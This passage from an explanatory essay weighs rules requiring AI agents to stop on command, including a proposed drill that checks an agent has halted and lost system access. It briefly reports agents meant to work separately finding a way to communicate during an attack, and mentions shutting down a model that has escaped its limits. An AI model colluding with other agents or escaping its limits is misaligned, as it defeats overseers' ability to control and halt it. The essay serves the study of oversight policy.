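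Still, a badly written rule could do harm. Requiring an instant halt in every case would leave some jobs in a dangerous state. Requiring an on-screen button wouldn't help stop an agent that starts work when an email arrives at night, when the user may not be at the screen.

A better rule would probably require that the agent actually stops. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach any systems. The article recommends that buyers insist on this drill before giving an agent access, and that they test agents in teams. In the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part. Testing one agent at a time could easily have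 missed that.

A drill like this tests the mechanism, which would answer part of Green's objection, but it wouldn't show whether anyone will notice when to use it. To find that out, a regulator would have to require tests with planted errors.

### Public support for a rule is a different measure

Suppose a poll found that 80% of people want the law to require an off switch for AI. That could be consistent with SAP's five-point effect, because people answering the poll would be thinking about everyone's agents, including those of a bank or an employer that they can't control. When they choose between two screens, they are thinking about one agent that they would operate themselves. Someone could sensibly want a law covering everyone's agents and hardly care about a stop button on her own.

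The two questions would probably also be about different controls. "Off switch" suggests a way to shut down a powerful model that has escaped its limits, as in the Lieu and Moran bill. SAP's respondents saw a stop/pause button on a tool for loading trucks.

Respondents also give up nothing by agreeing with a poll question, as in SAP's survey. A more informative poll would ask whether people would still support the rule if it had drawbacks, such as making agents 5% more expensive or occasionally shutting down a service they use because of a false alarm. Researchers could vary these details at random, as in a conjoint experiment, and ask the same people to choose an agent for their own work. If support for the rule stayed high while a stop button barely affected their choice of agent, that would be good evidence that people value a stop control mainly as protection from other people's agents.
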